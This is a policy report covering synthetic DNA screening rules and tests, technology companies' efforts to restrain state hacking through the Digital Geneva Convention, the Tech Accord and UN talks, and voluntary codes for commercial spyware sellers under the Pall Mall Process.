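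The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan for suppliers to screen sequences of 200 letters or more from April 26, 2025, and, from October 2026, to lower the threshold to 50 and look for harmful sequences beyond the regulated list. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Biden's order had also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

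On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late. Meanwhile, researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied, and some believed the 2023 guidance had lapsed along with the framework. Suppliers that wanted to keep screening could follow the consortium's protocol, which did not depend on the administration.

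### How many suppliers screen?

There is no reliable figure for the share of the world market served by suppliers that screen. The best available count comes from a map of suppliers by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses the map to show that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening procedures that an outsider can identify. This count probably understates coverage, because some firms may screen without advertising it and because a small local workshop counts as much as a multinational.

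Gaps in screening seem to be mostly among small suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently. Large Chinese firms such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part in the IGSC even though China has no national screening guidance.

Gaps at small firms still matter because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. This may work even among firms that screen. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that companies compile their lists of dangerous sequences independently, so one may flag an order that another would accept. IBBIS now offers free screening software, and so does SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT. This spares small suppliers the expense of buying software, but they still need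 someone who can judge flagged orders.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the IBBIS map is even roughly right, the industry is far from the coverage target. The accuracy target is harder to assess because nobody runs such tests across the whole industry.

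### What the published tests found

In 2024, MIT researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt carried out the largest set of test purchases. They asked 38 companies, 12 of them IGSC members, for disguised DNA sequences related to the 1918 influenza virus, which US law controls. Of the 38, 36 were willing to supply them.

The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The objection is fair for the customer check. A well-known university laboratory is the kind of buyer a supplier should trust, so the study does not show that a stranger would have succeeded. But if members followed the protocol for screening sequences and still did not flag a disguised order, the protocol needed to be stricter.

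AI tools for protein design pose a newer problem for screening. They can change a protein's makeup in ways intended to preserve its function, and the corresponding DNA may no longer resemble anything on a supplier's list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used such tools to redesign harmful proteins and tested whether screening software would still recognize them. Some programs failed to flag many of the redesigned sequences. The team then helped develop a fix, and in a second round, according to Epstein and colleagues, the software flagged all but 3 percent.

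This is probably the best evidence that cooperation with industry can improve screening. The team included scientists from two DNA suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and from organizations that develop screening tools, so the people who found the weakness could also help fix it. But the 3 percent figure applies only to the sequences the team chose, and no law required suppliers to install the fix.

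In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Horvitz (2026), later tested four repaired programs on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 letters without further changes, which exceeded the US framework's standard. The other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods, because AI design tools keep changing too.

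These software tests don't measure how well a company's staff handle flagged orders. Kane and Parker found that suppliers differed in how sensitive their screening was and in how they evaluated it, and attributed this to the lack of standardized oversight. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry body founded in 2024, grew out of an effort to give all suppliers a common test. By June 2026 it had published a roadmap but no test.

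### The rules in December 2026

The White House issued its replacement policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system that NIST has verified.

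NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and their screening systems instead of relying on each company's word. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The government is phasing in the policy, which will take full effect in October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI makes a similar point, since the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds. A later president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

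The policy's main gap is that it does not cover purchases by private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Such laboratories do an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers that sell to customers with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those that sell only to customers without it have little reason to start.

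Other governments have not gone further. Mehta and Hopkins, whose survey appeared in October 2026, list no country that already requires all suppliers to screen:

- The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would bind every business selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.
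- New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

American rules can nevertheless affect companies elsewhere. The United States accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers will have to meet the new standard to sell to federally funded laboratories there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

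### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

A bill in Congress would create such a rule. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes and sells synthesis equipment there, including resellers. Foreign companies would have to comply only if they sold to American customers.

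The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the regulations and would have to review them at least every two years. It would maintain one list of sequences of concern for all suppliers, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Suppliers would have to check both orders and customers. They would also need to be able to report worrying orders to a shared system, which would detect related orders at different companies without exposing customers' private data. No single supplier can detect these links today because it sees only its own sales.

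Commerce would audit suppliers and test them with mock orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could also sue, and a court could order the violation to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The larger sum might seriously threaten a start-up, but a multinational could absorb it far more easily than the European penalty of 5 percent of revenue. Losing approved status would probably hurt many suppliers more than the damages, because recipients of federal funds could no longer buy from them.

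Several provisions are meant to limit the burden. Commerce could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, let suppliers speed up orders from universities with a good record, and help suppliers with ambiguous results. Customer information in the shared system would be exempt from public records requests.

The bill has made little visible progress. It went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since. On November 12, NTI was still urging Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new version.

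### The case for compulsion and the objections

On June 3, 2026, scientists, AI and biotechnology executives, security specialists and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories describe the evidence on how much AI adds to biological threats today as "genuinely mixed", but argue that AI could reduce the need for expertise, which has so far held attackers back. They say the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They also ask for records of all synthesis orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. S. 3741 as introduced does not explicitly require suppliers to keep such records.

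One signatory, Jason Gammack, runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies. He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a supplier that skips it may win the business. He has an obvious interest here, since a law requiring screening would impose a cost on competitors that Ansa already bears. He gives no figures for lost orders, so it is hard to say how often careful suppliers lose out. Still, the White House policy also acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

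A law would not remove the cost of screening, which small suppliers would find harder to bear than large ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench the biggest firms, and suggest encouraging a market in outside screening services so that small suppliers need not build their own systems. Companies have also disagreed about which government should set the rules. In 2021 Maryland considered requiring suppliers to obtain a state certificate, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for operating without one. A local technology association objected that this was a matter for federal regulation, and the bill was withdrawn. Gammack makes a similar argument against a patchwork of state laws, but credits California for considering a law of its own.

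Customers may not want anyone to see a sequence that could become a valuable product, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA's software addresses both concerns by comparing orders with its database while both are encrypted. Deciding how much to publish about the suppliers is harder. Monrad and colleagues want to make it hard for an attacker to tell which companies might let an order through. But if test results stay secret, customers and the public cannot tell which companies are careless either. Confidential tests, such as those NIST is supposed to run, would at least let a government agency identify them.

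Benchtop machines are a problem because customers make the DNA themselves, so the supplier has no shipment to withhold. When HHS proposed to include them in its guidance in 2022, several commenters asked how a manufacturer could screen anything once the machine was in a customer's laboratory. Under the November 2026 policy, new machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this requirement does nothing about the many machines already in use. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require it.

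Some researchers doubt that compulsory screening would add much. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that it is largely for show, because the institutions where scientists use synthetic DNA already oversee their work. Others have argued that building a working virus takes practical skill that can't be bought online. Gronvall praised the voluntary guidance in 2010 and advised against stricter oversight, but in 2021 she testified in favor of Maryland's compulsory scheme. She now considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

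## Have technology companies changed the rules for state hacking?

Chemical makers and DNA suppliers mostly dealt with rules for their own products, but some software companies have tried to persuade governments to limit state hacking. Microsoft proposed a treaty in 2017, but governments did not take it up. A year later, Microsoft and 33 other firms promised not to help governments attack innocent people. The companies are still campaigning, but there is little sign that they have changed what any government does. Governments have also kept many companies and experts out of the UN talks on the rules.

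### Microsoft's proposed treaty

On February 14, 2017, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty to protect civilians from government hacking in peacetime. The name refers to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war. Smith argued that government hacking was making it more expensive for companies to respond to incidents and protect customers.

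Access Now's *A Digital Rights Approach to the Digital Geneva Convention and Tech Accord* (2018) sets out the proposal in detail. Governments would agree to:

- show restraint in developing cyberweapons, and keep any they made limited, precise, secure and not reusable;
- leave technology companies, other private firms and critical infrastructure alone;
- help companies detect attacks and recover from them;
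- adopt a clear policy on software flaws that strongly favored reporting them to the manufacturer;
- avoid spreading cyberweapons, and act against anyone who did;
- limit offensive operations so that they did not cause mass damage to civilian infrastructure.

The second commitment, the broadest, would have protected hospitals, electric companies, financial transactions and cloud services, along with the personal accounts of journalists and of citizens involved in elections. Governments would also have had to stop stealing trade secrets to help their own industries and stop putting "backdoors", or hidden means of access, into mass-market products.

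A treaty on state hacking would need a way to establish who had broken it, which is difficult because hackers can route an attack through computers in other countries. Microsoft therefore proposed an independent organization, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and name the states responsible. It would work with government experts, but governments could not veto its findings. Access Now, a digital rights group, doubted that one central body could stay neutral or resist political pressure. It preferred that many organizations investigate attacks using common standards of evidence.

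### Why governments did not take it up

Governments were already discussing these questions in a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts on the security of information technology, which the UN had convened since 2004. Several of these groups agreed on reports, but the one that met in 2016 and 2017 did not. Access Now attributes the failure to continuing disagreement over how international law applies to digital technology. Given that disagreement over existing law, governments were unlikely to agree on a new treaty.

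In 2011, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith warned that states disagreed about which cyber practices to outlaw, and even about what the problem was. *Privatized Cybersecurity Law* (Kilovaty, 2020) quotes this warning in describing the gap that companies were trying to fill.

Hurel and Lobato report in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* that government officials pointed to the many existing initiatives and struggled to see what a Digital Geneva Convention would add. Other skeptics said some of the vulnerabilities came from insecure software, which is the industry's own responsibility.

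Microsoft was also asking governments to give up a lot. An intelligence agency that reports a software flaw to the manufacturer can expect to lose that way into other people's computers. Lamberth and Scharre found that arms control has mostly succeeded with weapons that armies did not particularly value. The treaty would have placed its main obligations on governments, while companies would have gained protection from attack. Chemical manufacturers had been in a better position to influence their treaty, because governments were already negotiating it and the companies could offer their plants for trial inspections.

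Access Now worried that the language of war in the name "Digital Geneva Convention" might encourage governments to believe they were in a permanent armed conflict online and to respond accordingly. It also pointed out that a peacetime agreement would not cover wartime hacking. The group suggested the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as better models because both apply at all times. Microsoft had cited these treaties as successes.

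### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Nokia and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a voluntary commitment with four principles. Signatories promise to protect all their customers from attack, whoever the attacker is, and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". They also promise to help users and developers improve their security, and to work together, for example by sharing information about threats.

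The second promise is the closest to arms control, but it leaves a large gap because it covers only attacks on "innocent" citizens and enterprises. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* (2018) asks who would decide whether a person or company was innocent, and by what criteria. Because of that word, reportedly added at the last minute, a company could help a government hack a suspected criminal, or a business that the government considered hostile, and still claim to have kept its promise.

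The text also mentioned public reporting on progress toward goals, but did not define the goals. Global Partners Digital, which promotes human rights in digital policy, asked what a signatory would do if a government demanded private messages, citing secret intelligence about an urgent threat. The Accord did not specify a response. It also did not require companies to assess their own performance, although company members of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that also includes human rights groups, academics and investors, already did so.

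The Accord came when it did largely because of two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which together caused several billion dollars in damage. North Korean hackers were suspected of the first and Russian hackers of the second. FedEx and the shipping company Maersk each reportedly lost $300 million. The cyber policy researcher Tim Maurer writes in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that the attacks helped make security a regular subject at board meetings. No software firm could prevent such losses alone, so companies had a commercial reason to want restraint from governments. Global Partners Digital notes that new European privacy rules were about to take effect, and suggests that companies may also have used the Accord to show they could behave responsibly without more laws.

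According to Access Now, all 34 founders of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord were based in the United States or Europe. Maurer asked how the group would respond if Chinese or Russian companies tried to join. This mattered because its members could do little about attacks by governments that relied on other suppliers. The Accord had about 150 signatories by July 2022 and about the same number in June 2026, according to its *Year 8 Report*. North America accounts for 60 percent of them, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa for 30 percent. The Asia-Pacific region accounts for only 5 percent, or seven or eight companies.

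No outside body checks whether signatories keep their promises. The group's secretariat publishes an annual report, similar to the self-reporting found in some treaties, but it covers the group's activities more than its members' conduct. On the promise not to assist attacks, the 2026 report describes contributions to the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to control the market in hacking tools. It gives no example of a signatory turning down a government request or losing a contract. Companies may have refused such requests in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether any signatory has given up business to keep the promise.

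### Norm entrepreneurs or private lawmakers?

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for someone who tries to establish a norm, or shared expectation about conduct. In the standard account, the entrepreneur first persuades some governments to adopt the norm. Those governments then press others to follow, and eventually most governments take it for granted. Many norms never get past the first stage.

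Hurel and Lobato apply this idea to Microsoft and find the company unusual. Companies that promote norms generally start with their own industry, adopting a code and encouraging competitors to copy it. Microsoft did some of this, but it also tried to change how governments behave, which is more typical of campaign groups. It created a diplomacy team and, as Maurer recounts, hired former diplomats from international organizations. Gorwa and Peez (2018), in *Tech Companies as Cybersecurity Norm Entrepreneurs*, use the same concept in a critical analysis of the Accord.

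The term "norm entrepreneur" describes what Microsoft was attempting and doesn't imply that it succeeded. Hurel and Lobato place the company at the first stage and write that the effect of its proposed convention "remains to be seen", though they think its example might encourage other companies to try something similar.

Kilovaty is more worried about the companies' power. He accepts that Microsoft had good reason to act, because attacks by governments harm users and damage trust in technology firms. But nobody elected these firms, and nothing guarantees that rules they write will be fair or transparent. Kilovaty argues that they are "effectively becoming legislators" of global cybersecurity law. That seems too strong given what followed, since governments did not adopt Microsoft's treaty and later excluded the companies' association from formal UN talks. The concern about accountability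 is more convincing for the Accord, because its signatories wrote their own promises and nobody else can enforce them.

Some government officials complained that Microsoft wanted rules for everyone but itself. Maurer reports that after the company published a paper on norms in 2015, officials asked why it dealt only with governments. Microsoft expanded its proposals in 2016 to cover industry. Critics then asked why no other companies were arguing for norms, and the Accord was partly a response to both complaints.

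These changes answered some of the criticism. The Accord commits companies to designing secure products, and Microsoft has let governments inspect some of its source code under controlled conditions. But Maurer asked whether signatories would write their commitments into their terms of service and contracts, and the Accord's principles do not require them to. A company can therefore sign without telling the public what it sells to armed forces or intelligence agencies. Access Now noted more broadly that some private companies were helping governments carry out harmful operations, by building the technology or by giving in to official demands.

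### The Paris Call and the CyberPeace Institute

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Governments, companies and civil-society groups can endorse its nine voluntary principles. Several resemble parts of Microsoft's proposal, including those on protecting infrastructure, preventing the theft of trade secrets and limiting the spread of malicious tools. But the Call does not create an organization to investigate violations.

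The Paris Call also opposes private "hack-back", in which a company that has been attacked breaks into the attacker's computers. This rule restrains companies themselves. In August 2026 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* cited the Call in arguing that technology companies should defend their users and cooperate with the authorities, but should not carry out attacks or retaliate on their own.

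The CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit founded in Geneva in 2019 with support from Microsoft and other donors, has helped charities and other vulnerable organizations defend themselves, partly by matching them with volunteers from companies. It has also documented the harm that attacks do to civilians. Kilovaty had identified a "Cyber Red Cross", which would help victims and investigate attacks, as one of the industry's main ideas. The institute does some of what such a body might do, but it has no treaty behind it and cannot require governments to cooperate. It can still help a charity under attack even if no government changes its behavior.

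### Who gets into the UN talks

The UN's expert groups were small, and companies had no regular seat in them. In 2019 the UN began the Open-Ended Working Group, a forum that was open to all member states and gave outside organizations more chances to take part. Microsoft had high hopes for this kind of diplomacy and had opened an office at the UN in New York.

Under the working group's rules, a single government could block an outside organization. In the summer of 2022, governments rejected 32 applicants and accepted at least 71, according to SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*. The rejected applicants included the Tech Accord and FIRST, an association of specialists who respond to cyberattacks. Russia and Ukraine cast most of the vetoes. Russia objected mainly to American and other Western organizations, and Ukraine mainly to groups based in Russia or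 aligned with it.

Rejected organizations could still join informal consultations, but accredited ones could speak at formal meetings and submit comments for the working group's website. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected* argued that companies' knowledge of attackers' methods would help governments, and that vetoes based on affiliation or location only polarized the talks further. The case for limiting companies' role is that they do not represent citizens. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made this point to SC Media but acknowledged that any agreement would need substantial private-sector support to work.

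In July 2025, governments agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the change arguably as significant as the working group's discussions of how governments should behave. The new body held its first substantive meeting from July 20 to 24, 2026.

The Global Mechanism also lets a single government block an applicant. Under the rules set out by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, an objecting government must inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair can then consult for up to three months to try to resolve the objection. If that fails, only a consensus of governments can admit the applicant. The *Position Statement* from interface discussed a majority vote as a last resort, but the final rules do not provide for one.

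An accredited company or nonprofit keeps its status for the rest of a five-year cycle. It can attend the main meetings, speak in sessions set aside for outside organizations, and sometimes speak after governments if time allows. Its role is "strictly consultative", and its contributions must be apolitical. Only governments can negotiate and make decisions.

*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the first round, more than half, compared with just under a third in 2022. Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh's and Kaspar's own organizations were among those blocked. Other counts differ. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that won accreditation, says the secretariat reported 70 applications from nongovernmental organizations, while a speaker at the July meeting referred to objections against more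 than 60 organizations.

Companies had some presence. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair lists 14 accredited organizations that had asked to speak. They included an Italian security company, IMQ Intuity, and FIRST, which had failed to get in four years earlier. A representative of a Moscow university argued at the session for legally binding agreements. Neither Microsoft nor the Tech Accord was on the list, though that alone does not show that a government had blocked them. Both signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), a protest that accredited groups also signed.

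Governments remain divided over the vetoes. In its summary of the July meeting, UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some believe vetoes threaten inclusive participation and hinder access to expert advice. Others reply that the agreed rules allow objections and that objections help keep the discussions from becoming politicized.

Blocked organizations can still send written comments, hold events alongside the meetings and take part in the mechanism's informal thematic groups, which are due to meet from December 7 to 11, 2026. Hakmeh and Kaspar value these groups but point out that advice has less influence once governments have settled on a text. The vetoes may hurt poorer countries more, since wealthy governments can consult companies at home.

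### Can any rule or restraint be traced to the companies?

Industry influenced particular provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as managed access. Similar influence is harder to identify in the UN's texts on cyber operations.

The UN's eleven voluntary norms for governments overlap with what Microsoft wanted, for example on protecting critical infrastructure. But they date from 2015, before Microsoft proposed the Digital Geneva Convention, so they cannot have come from that proposal. Microsoft had published earlier papers on norms, including one in 2014, and these could have influenced the experts who drafted the UN norms. Similar wording would not prove this, since governments were discussing many of the same ideas. Stronger evidence would have to come from drafts or from the negotiators.

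The Paris Call is a better candidate because governments and companies both endorsed it, and it shares several aims with Microsoft's plan. But an endorsement does not show who wrote a particular principle or whether a government behaved differently because of it.

The companies also got part of what they wanted when the UN created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The Tech Accord had supported a standing forum in 2022, but the proposal it backed came from France and already had the support of more than 50 governments. The companies wanted a secure place for industry in any new forum, but a single government can still exclude them from the Global Mechanism. In its 2026 report, the Accord welcomed the new body but did not claim credit for it, and complained that requiring consensus would lead to weak agreements.

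The companies clearly failed to get their way on another UN agreement, a treaty on cybercrime. The Tech Accord and human rights groups criticized the treaty, fearing that authoritarian governments could abuse it, but more than 70 states signed it in October 2025. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an addition. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees the meeting as another opportunity for Russia to promote government control of information.

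States have mostly moved in the opposite direction from what the companies asked for. The Accord's 2026 report describes several governments adding offensive capabilities to their national strategies, and American use of cyber operations in the war with Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It concludes that international cybersecurity is getting worse, and rates the situation at 95 degrees on a scale where 100 means extensive cyber warfare. The number is not very informative, because the group changed its scale this year and the 2026 reading is lower than the one for 2025, even though the report says security is worsening. The overall conclusion still carries some weight, because the group exists to promote restraint and would have good reason to report any progress it found.

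Eight years after the first companies signed, the Accord also acknowledges that business and the security community still have no common agenda for international cooperation against cyberattacks. It is now drafting one, the Blueprint for Global Cyber Stability, which would set priorities such as minimum protections for critical infrastructure and faster cross-border help during an attack. Companies could do some of this work without a treaty, but they would still depend on governments to stop launching attacks.

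## Can firms that sell hacking tools be brought under a common code?

The companies behind the Cybersecurity Tech Accord wanted governments to stop hacking their customers, but other companies make their money selling governments the tools to do it. In November 2026, after almost three years of talks led by Britain and France, 14 governments endorsed guidelines for these sellers. The guidelines are voluntary, and the vendors with the worst records stayed largely outside the talks. Abuse continues even though export controls, sanctions and a lawsuit have hurt some of those vendors far more than the guidelines have.

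### Who sells hacking tools, and who buys them

The best-known commercial cyber intrusion capability is phone spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The customer, usually a police force or intelligence agency, chooses a phone to attack. The spyware enters through a software flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed, sometimes without the owner touching anything. The customer can then read messages or switch on the microphone.

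There is also a market in the flaws themselves and in hackers for hire. The *Code of Practice for States* (2025) from the Pall Mall Process, the British and French initiative, describes a chain of researchers, developers, brokers, resellers, investors and operators. The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* reports that some participants in the initiative worry this trade rewards people for hoarding flaws instead of getting them fixed.

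The number of buyers has grown. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. British intelligence now puts the number at about 100. These figures cover purchases, so they do not show how many governments use the tools today, or how often. The agency also says the targets now include bankers and wealthy executives as well as journalists and dissidents, according to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

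*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in the spyware market across 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors, and the rest were mostly investors, individuals, holding companies, subsidiaries and suppliers. A single vendor can operate in several countries. Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, had companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia, so no one government could see or license all of its business. Intermediaries make the trade even harder to follow. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential to the supply chain and identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy.

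### The export controls of 2013

The first international attempt to control these sales used export licenses. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an informal agreement among exporting countries, 41 of them in 2013. Members agree by consensus on a list of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each decides under its own law whether to permit a particular sale. In December 2013 they accepted a British proposal to add tools for working with "intrusion software". The term covered software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

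Under the controls, exporters needed a license for products that created, delivered, operated or communicated with intrusion software, and for the technology used to develop it, but not for the software itself. This covered the control system that a spyware company ships to a police force, but not a traveler who crossed a border with an infected phone. It also covered much of defenders' work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and sends the program to the manufacturer, who may be abroad. Companies that test their clients' networks by breaking into them use tools much like an attacker's.

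In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required a license to export hacking tools to any country except Canada. The proposal received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, and that nobody should need one to report a bug. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan that year because licenses were hard to get in time.

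The department abandoned its draft and in 2016 sought changes to the international text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also limited the software control to tools that create, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, so a product was no longer covered merely because it communicated with such software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

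The researchers had a good case, and the changes addressed much of it while keeping spyware vendors subject to export controls. A more serious weakness is that licenses depend on the governments that issue them. The Italian company Hacking Team held a general license to sell to many countries until Italy revoked it in 2016, months after leaked emails had exposed sales to repressive governments. Israel, home to several leading vendors, is not a Wassenaar member, although its own controls largely follow the list. Officials also still need help with the rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann 2026) tries to clarify for them how the controls apply to these tools.

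### A code for governments first

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at Lancaster House in London in February 2024. NCC Group, a British security company that signed the founding declaration, counted 34 states, 39 companies and 26 civil-society representatives at the launch. The declaration committed the process to developing principles and policy options for governments, industry and civil society. *Le processus de Pall Mall* (Rolland, 2025), a French diplomat's account, begins with a warning from Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, that the spread of hacking tools is a "time bomb".

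Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta are among the backers of the Pall Mall Process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. Spyware breaks into their products, so they stand to gain if its sellers show restraint. Other participants, such as NCC Group, Thales and the French firm YesWeHack, do not market the kinds of intrusion services that help governments persecute critics abroad. The companies whose products had been linked to abuse were absent from the launch, though The Record reported in April 2025 that NSO had made early contact with the process.

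The organizers began with governments, as the buyers of these tools. A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, brought together 45 states and international organizations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), and produced the Code of Practice for States. Twenty-one countries signed at first, including Austria and Hungary, which had both had spyware scandals. The United States joined later that month, and the total has since reached 27.

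The code's four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Governments that support it say they will consider the risk of repression when they license exports, and approve sales only to a specific user for a defined, lawful purpose. They should limit their own use to lawful purposes such as protecting national security and fighting serious crime, and have an independent body review it. The code also covers former government hackers, who may take their skills to irresponsible companies. It mentions criminal proceedings and financial or travel restrictions as ways to penalize those responsible for abuse.

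Much of the code's wording is weak, however. Of its 47 practices, 17 commit governments only to "exploring" opportunities. One of the 17 is about excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, which is probably the strongest influence a buyer has. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the code neither forbids governments from buying high-risk spyware nor requires them to tell manufacturers about the flaws they buy. The Center also worries that a passage on controls for researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, the same problem that held up the Wassenaar rules.

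The code may still have had some effect inside governments. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, quotes Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who says that drafting it started new debates among officials. But she adds that without a way to hold governments to account, the code is a "mere declaration of intent". She thinks governments are unlikely to accept one, because many, especially those with less capable intelligence services, consider these tools important to their security.

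### The guidelines for sellers

Britain and France consulted on rules for industry from November 20 to December 22, 2025. The UK government's *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025) invited companies in the trade to contribute, without requiring them to join the process. Of 68 responses, 27 came from private companies, some of them in the Middle East. Panagiotopoulos, who saw a summary, reports that respondents emphasized vetting customers, checking suppliers and disclosing who owns a company. Firms did these things unevenly, depending on their size, maturity and commitment.

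A discussion at a Washington hacking conference in January 2026 showed how little the organizers had to offer sellers. CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* describes the discussion without naming the speakers, as the meeting's rules required. One participant had not heard "anything that makes me want to do any of this". Another suggested that governments could make the rules more attractive by harmonizing their purchasing, so that a vendor could meet one set of standards and sell to several countries. A foreign official said governments could also shun companies that did not sign up. Either approach would give vendors a commercial reason to comply, but a vendor might still earn more by selling to governments that ignored the rules.

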